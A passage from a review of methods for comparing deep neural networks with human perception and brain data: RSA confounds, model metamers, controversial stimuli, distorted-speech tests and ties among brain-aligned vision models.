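Dujmović and colleagues produced the same effect in real networks. They trained one VGG-16 on ordinary small photographs and others on copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. The networks trained on the copies classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing else. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the ordinary network's distances between categories. With the pixels present, the network trained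 on this version had about as high an RSA score with the ordinary network as two ordinary networks had with each other. When the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances, the score was much lower.

In a similar test with monkeys, a network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each picture matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

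The researchers had designed these confounds to fit the target matrix, and such a fit is unlikely to arise by accident. In another experiment, they used only the ordinary hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for animate things near one another and those for faces closer still. The resulting network matched human brain scans as well as one trained on natural photographs. Real pictures have this kind of structure, because cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture and differ from ships in all three. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that such confounds are plausible in existing datasets, but they can't say whether any published result depends on one.

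Results from similarity studies fit this concern. The networks that Kaniuth and colleagues tested predicted judgments of varied objects very well, but judgments within a single category much less well. Broad categories differ in many ways, so a network can separate them using almost any feature. Judgments within a category may also simply depend on details that networks represent poorly.

RSA can make similar systems look different, too. A network with ten units for shininess and one for roundness contains the same information as a network with one unit for each, but shininess has far more effect on the distances between its responses. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that extra copies of features can make the distance matrices of two such networks arbitrarily different. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks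 that did the same complex computation on different features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. RSA scores, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of whether two systems process information in the same way.

### The defence of prediction

Several researchers defended prediction in commentaries on the article by Bowers and colleagues. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued for shared benchmarks that score many models on the same brain and behavioural data, and for expanding these benchmarks with new human experiments. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others pointed out that networks perform visual tasks and make a prediction for any picture, which most psychological theories can't do. When one network fails an experiment, researchers can build another based on a different hypothesis.

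*Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) takes the middle position that a successful model must predict and explain both controlled experiments and observational data. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes fixing the failures by changing the networks' training data and how they learn.

These are good reasons to keep working with networks. The theory that people compare objects by shape doesn't predict how alike two particular chairs will look, whereas a network makes a prediction that can be tested. But the replies support testing networks on more kinds of data, including experiments, and don't show that a high score on ordinary photographs is enough to conclude that a network perceives as people do. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running key psychological experiments on networks, makes this broader testing easier.

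Another defence appeals to holism, the philosophical view that a representation gets its content from how its parts relate to one another. On this view, two systems with the same similarity matrix represent the items in the same way by definition. This is close to how psychologists since Shepard have treated similarity judgments. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the matrix depends on the items tested. The shininess and roundness systems would count as representing the world in the same way if tested on one set of four objects, but in different ways if tested on another. Holism would justify the inference only if the match held for every item that people could judge.

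### Stimuli that a network treats as the same

Networks have to discard information as they process an input. A network that recognizes cats, for example, should ignore where in the picture the cat is. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks ignore the same things as people. It used model metamers, which Feather and others had introduced in 2019. A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces almost the same representation in a network as a natural one.

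The procedure starts with random noise, x, and a natural stimulus, x₀. It repeatedly changes the noise, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖f(x₀)‖

where f is the output of the chosen layer. The researchers kept a metamer only if its representation matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of natural stimuli did, and if the network gave both the same label.

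Groups of about 20 people then tried to recognize the metamers. For pictures, they chose among 16 categories. For speech, they typed the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 793 possible words. Feather and colleagues tested recognition because it is more lenient than asking whether the metamer and the original looked or sounded the same. People can notice differences that a network trained on one task does not need to preserve.

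People could usually recognize metamers made from early layers. They were near chance on metamers made from the last layers of ten vision networks, and many of those pictures looked like noise. Recognition also fell sharply for metamers made from the late layers of two networks trained to recognize spoken words. Self-supervised vision networks gave similar results, so training with labels is not the cause.

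Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to fool it, made metamers easier for people to recognize. People still recognized metamers from late layers less well than natural stimuli. When people could not recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks detect. Human perception might have idiosyncrasies of this kind too, but nobody can yet make the equivalent metamers for a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such idiosyncrasies are inevitable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

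A metamer and its original have a cosine of almost exactly 1 in the matched layer, so any similarity model that uses only that layer treats a picture of a cat and its noise-like metamer as nearly identical. Reweighting can't fix this if the vectors are equal, because applying the same transformation to equal vectors gives equal results. Retraining the whole network on human judgments might fix it, but Feather and colleagues did not test networks trained that way.

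Passing the test would prove little by itself, because a system that copied its input would pass. Failing is more informative, although the brain could still contain a similar representation alongside others. The failure also involves stimuli that people never encounter in daily life, so a network could fail the test and still predict judgments of photographs well.

### Images chosen to make models disagree

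Ordinary test pictures do little to show which of two accurate networks is more like people, because both usually give the right answer. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On photographs taken in the same way, this network could match people's answers more often than one that relies on the animals' appearance.

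Their solution was to generate images on which two networks disagree. To make model A see a 7 and model B see a 3, they started from noise and adjusted the image to increase

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7. Because c is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if both networks are confident and contradict each other. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.05 to a 7 and 0.8 to a 3, c is 0.8. A person who looks at the image can't agree with both networks, and someone who sees no digit at all contradicts both.

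Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Another 60 people did the same for ten kinds of object in small photographs and generated images. Images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed usually looked meaningless to people. The best predictor for digits was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and selects the one that best accounts for the image. For objects, it was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are. None of the models reached the noise ceiling.

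The rankings changed on ordinary images, where the usual classifiers predicted people's ratings of digits better than the generative model did, and a version of VGG-16 best predicted their ratings of objects. A researcher who used only ordinary images would have chosen a different model as the most human-like.

The test covered recognition of small, simple images, and the networks it used are now old. Researchers could still apply the method to similarity by choosing triplets on which two models pick different odd ones out, as with the balloon, the knife and the wool. A few hundred such triplets might distinguish two models that score the same on millions of random triplets.

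### Distorted speech

Hearing researchers have long distorted speech to find out which parts of the sound listeners need. In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) ran a series of standard hearing experiments on speech recognisers and compared the results with people's. Some systems resembled people on some tests, but all differed from people in how they used the regular vibration of the voice and the fine structure of sound (the rapid oscillations within each frequency band). Newer, more accurate systems tended to match people better.

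In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested four speech recognisers, including DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0. They varied the strength of each distortion and compared the shape of the recognisers' error curves with published curves for people.

| Distortion | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the sound within short windows | Get worse as the windows lengthen | The same pattern, with speech lost at about 2 milliseconds |
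| Playing short windows backwards | Understand windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds almost perfectly | A similar pattern |
| Speeding up or slowing down | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, less well with fast speech | The same pattern |
| Replacing parts with noise or silence | Do well at some window lengths and badly at others | Differ from one another, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
| Speeding up, then inserting silence | Recover when the silence restores the original timing | Get steadily worse |

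In the last distortion, repackaging, a computer might compress each quarter-second of speech to a third of its length and add 167 milliseconds of silence, so that the recording lasts as long as before. People understand this much better than compressed speech without the gaps. The gaps did not restore the performance of any of the four recognisers at any setting.

Adolfi and colleagues caution that the matching curves may reflect the structure of speech more than shared processing. If the useful information in speech lies at certain timescales, destroying it will hurt any system that recognizes speech, however it works. The failure on repackaged speech is harder to dismiss, since four different designs all erred in the same direction. Some theories attribute people's recovery to brain rhythms that process speech in chunks of roughly fixed length, and others to sudden changes in loudness that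 mark where chunks begin.

Adolfi and colleagues expect that more training or larger networks would not be enough to produce this recovery. Their experiment doesn't test that prediction, because all four recognisers learned from the same collection of read English and none was modified to see what would help. Recognisers have since improved a great deal. According to Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise*, systems built with millions of hours of recordings range from normal to mildly impaired compared with human listeners. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes systems that sometimes outperform people but need far more training. Equal accuracy in noise wouldn't show that a recogniser recovers from repackaging, just as wav2vec 2.0's success with single recordings didn't show that it could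 predict which phone contrasts people find hard.

### Very different models with similar scores

Comparisons with the brain have a related problem, because different networks can score about equally well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. For most brain regions, several networks were effectively equivalent, meaning that their average scores fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. The top group overall included two versions of CLIP, a network that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video.

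Still, 26 networks trained on indoor scenes scored clearly worse than the rest. The study had only ten people, so the confidence intervals are wide, and a larger study might find fewer ties among the networks.

To break the ties, the researchers looked at relations between regions. They measured how well activity in one region of a person's brain matched activity in every region of another person's brain. Each region had a distinctive pattern of matches that was similar across people. A network layer that resembles the first visual area should reproduce that area's pattern, matching nearby areas well and distant ones less well. Every network fell short of the agreement between brains, and the V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the highest ordinary scores, failed for most regions.

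The study has no behavioural data, but similarity scores partly share the same weakness. In the THINGS comparisons, after researchers fitted a linear probe, networks that differed only in architecture scored nearly the same. So did ViT-G and the image-text models, despite their different training.

Raw behavioural scores separate models better, but fitting a flexible transformation removes much of the difference between models. Fitting had a similar effect on the brain data. When Höfling and colleagues predicted brain activity with a fitted regression, the best networks matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did, but they did not with RSA, which involves no fitting. Behavioural scores have more room to improve, because even the best probed networks fall short of the noise ceiling for THINGS. Testing models on several tasks would also help, since Athreya and Malladi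 found that a model's rank on one task only loosely predicts its rank on another.

### Three uses and what they require

Whether these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants from the model. Höfling and colleagues distinguish models used as tools, which only have to predict, from models of how the brain computes. A third aim of similarity studies is to find out what information a representation contains.

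An engineer who wants a stand-in for human ratings needs accurate predictions for new items like the ones the tool will judge. It doesn't matter whether the network uses shininess or roundness, as long as the two go together in those items. The tool needs new tests whenever the source of the pictures changes, and also if another program adjusts pictures to improve their score, because Feather and colleagues made their metamers that way. A metric such as LPIPS should be less vulnerable to such adjustments than one based on a late layer alone, since it also compares early layers, and pictures matched at early layers usually remain recognizable.

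To measure what information a representation contains, researchers need to test on objects they did not use for fitting and rule out simpler explanations for accurate predictions. CLIP's large improvement with a linear probe is good evidence that its features contain much of the information needed to predict people's choices about new objects. It isn't evidence that CLIP uses that information when it matches pictures with captions, or that people use the same features. Testing a more specific claim, such as that a layer represents roundness, requires objects whose roundness varies independently of their shininess. A poor score from one kind of probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because another kind might recover it.

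To show that a model explains perception, researchers need experiments that change one thing and check whether people and the model respond the same way. The model should make the same mistakes as people, and researchers should be able to identify which part of it causes them and remove them by altering that part. Some speech studies come closer to this than most image studies, because they vary the language a network learns and compare the resulting change with the difference between two groups of listeners. Even then, a model that reproduces one effect may not reproduce another. The hidden Markov recognisers, for example, reproduced the difficulty with /r/ and /l/ but mostly not the one with vowel length.
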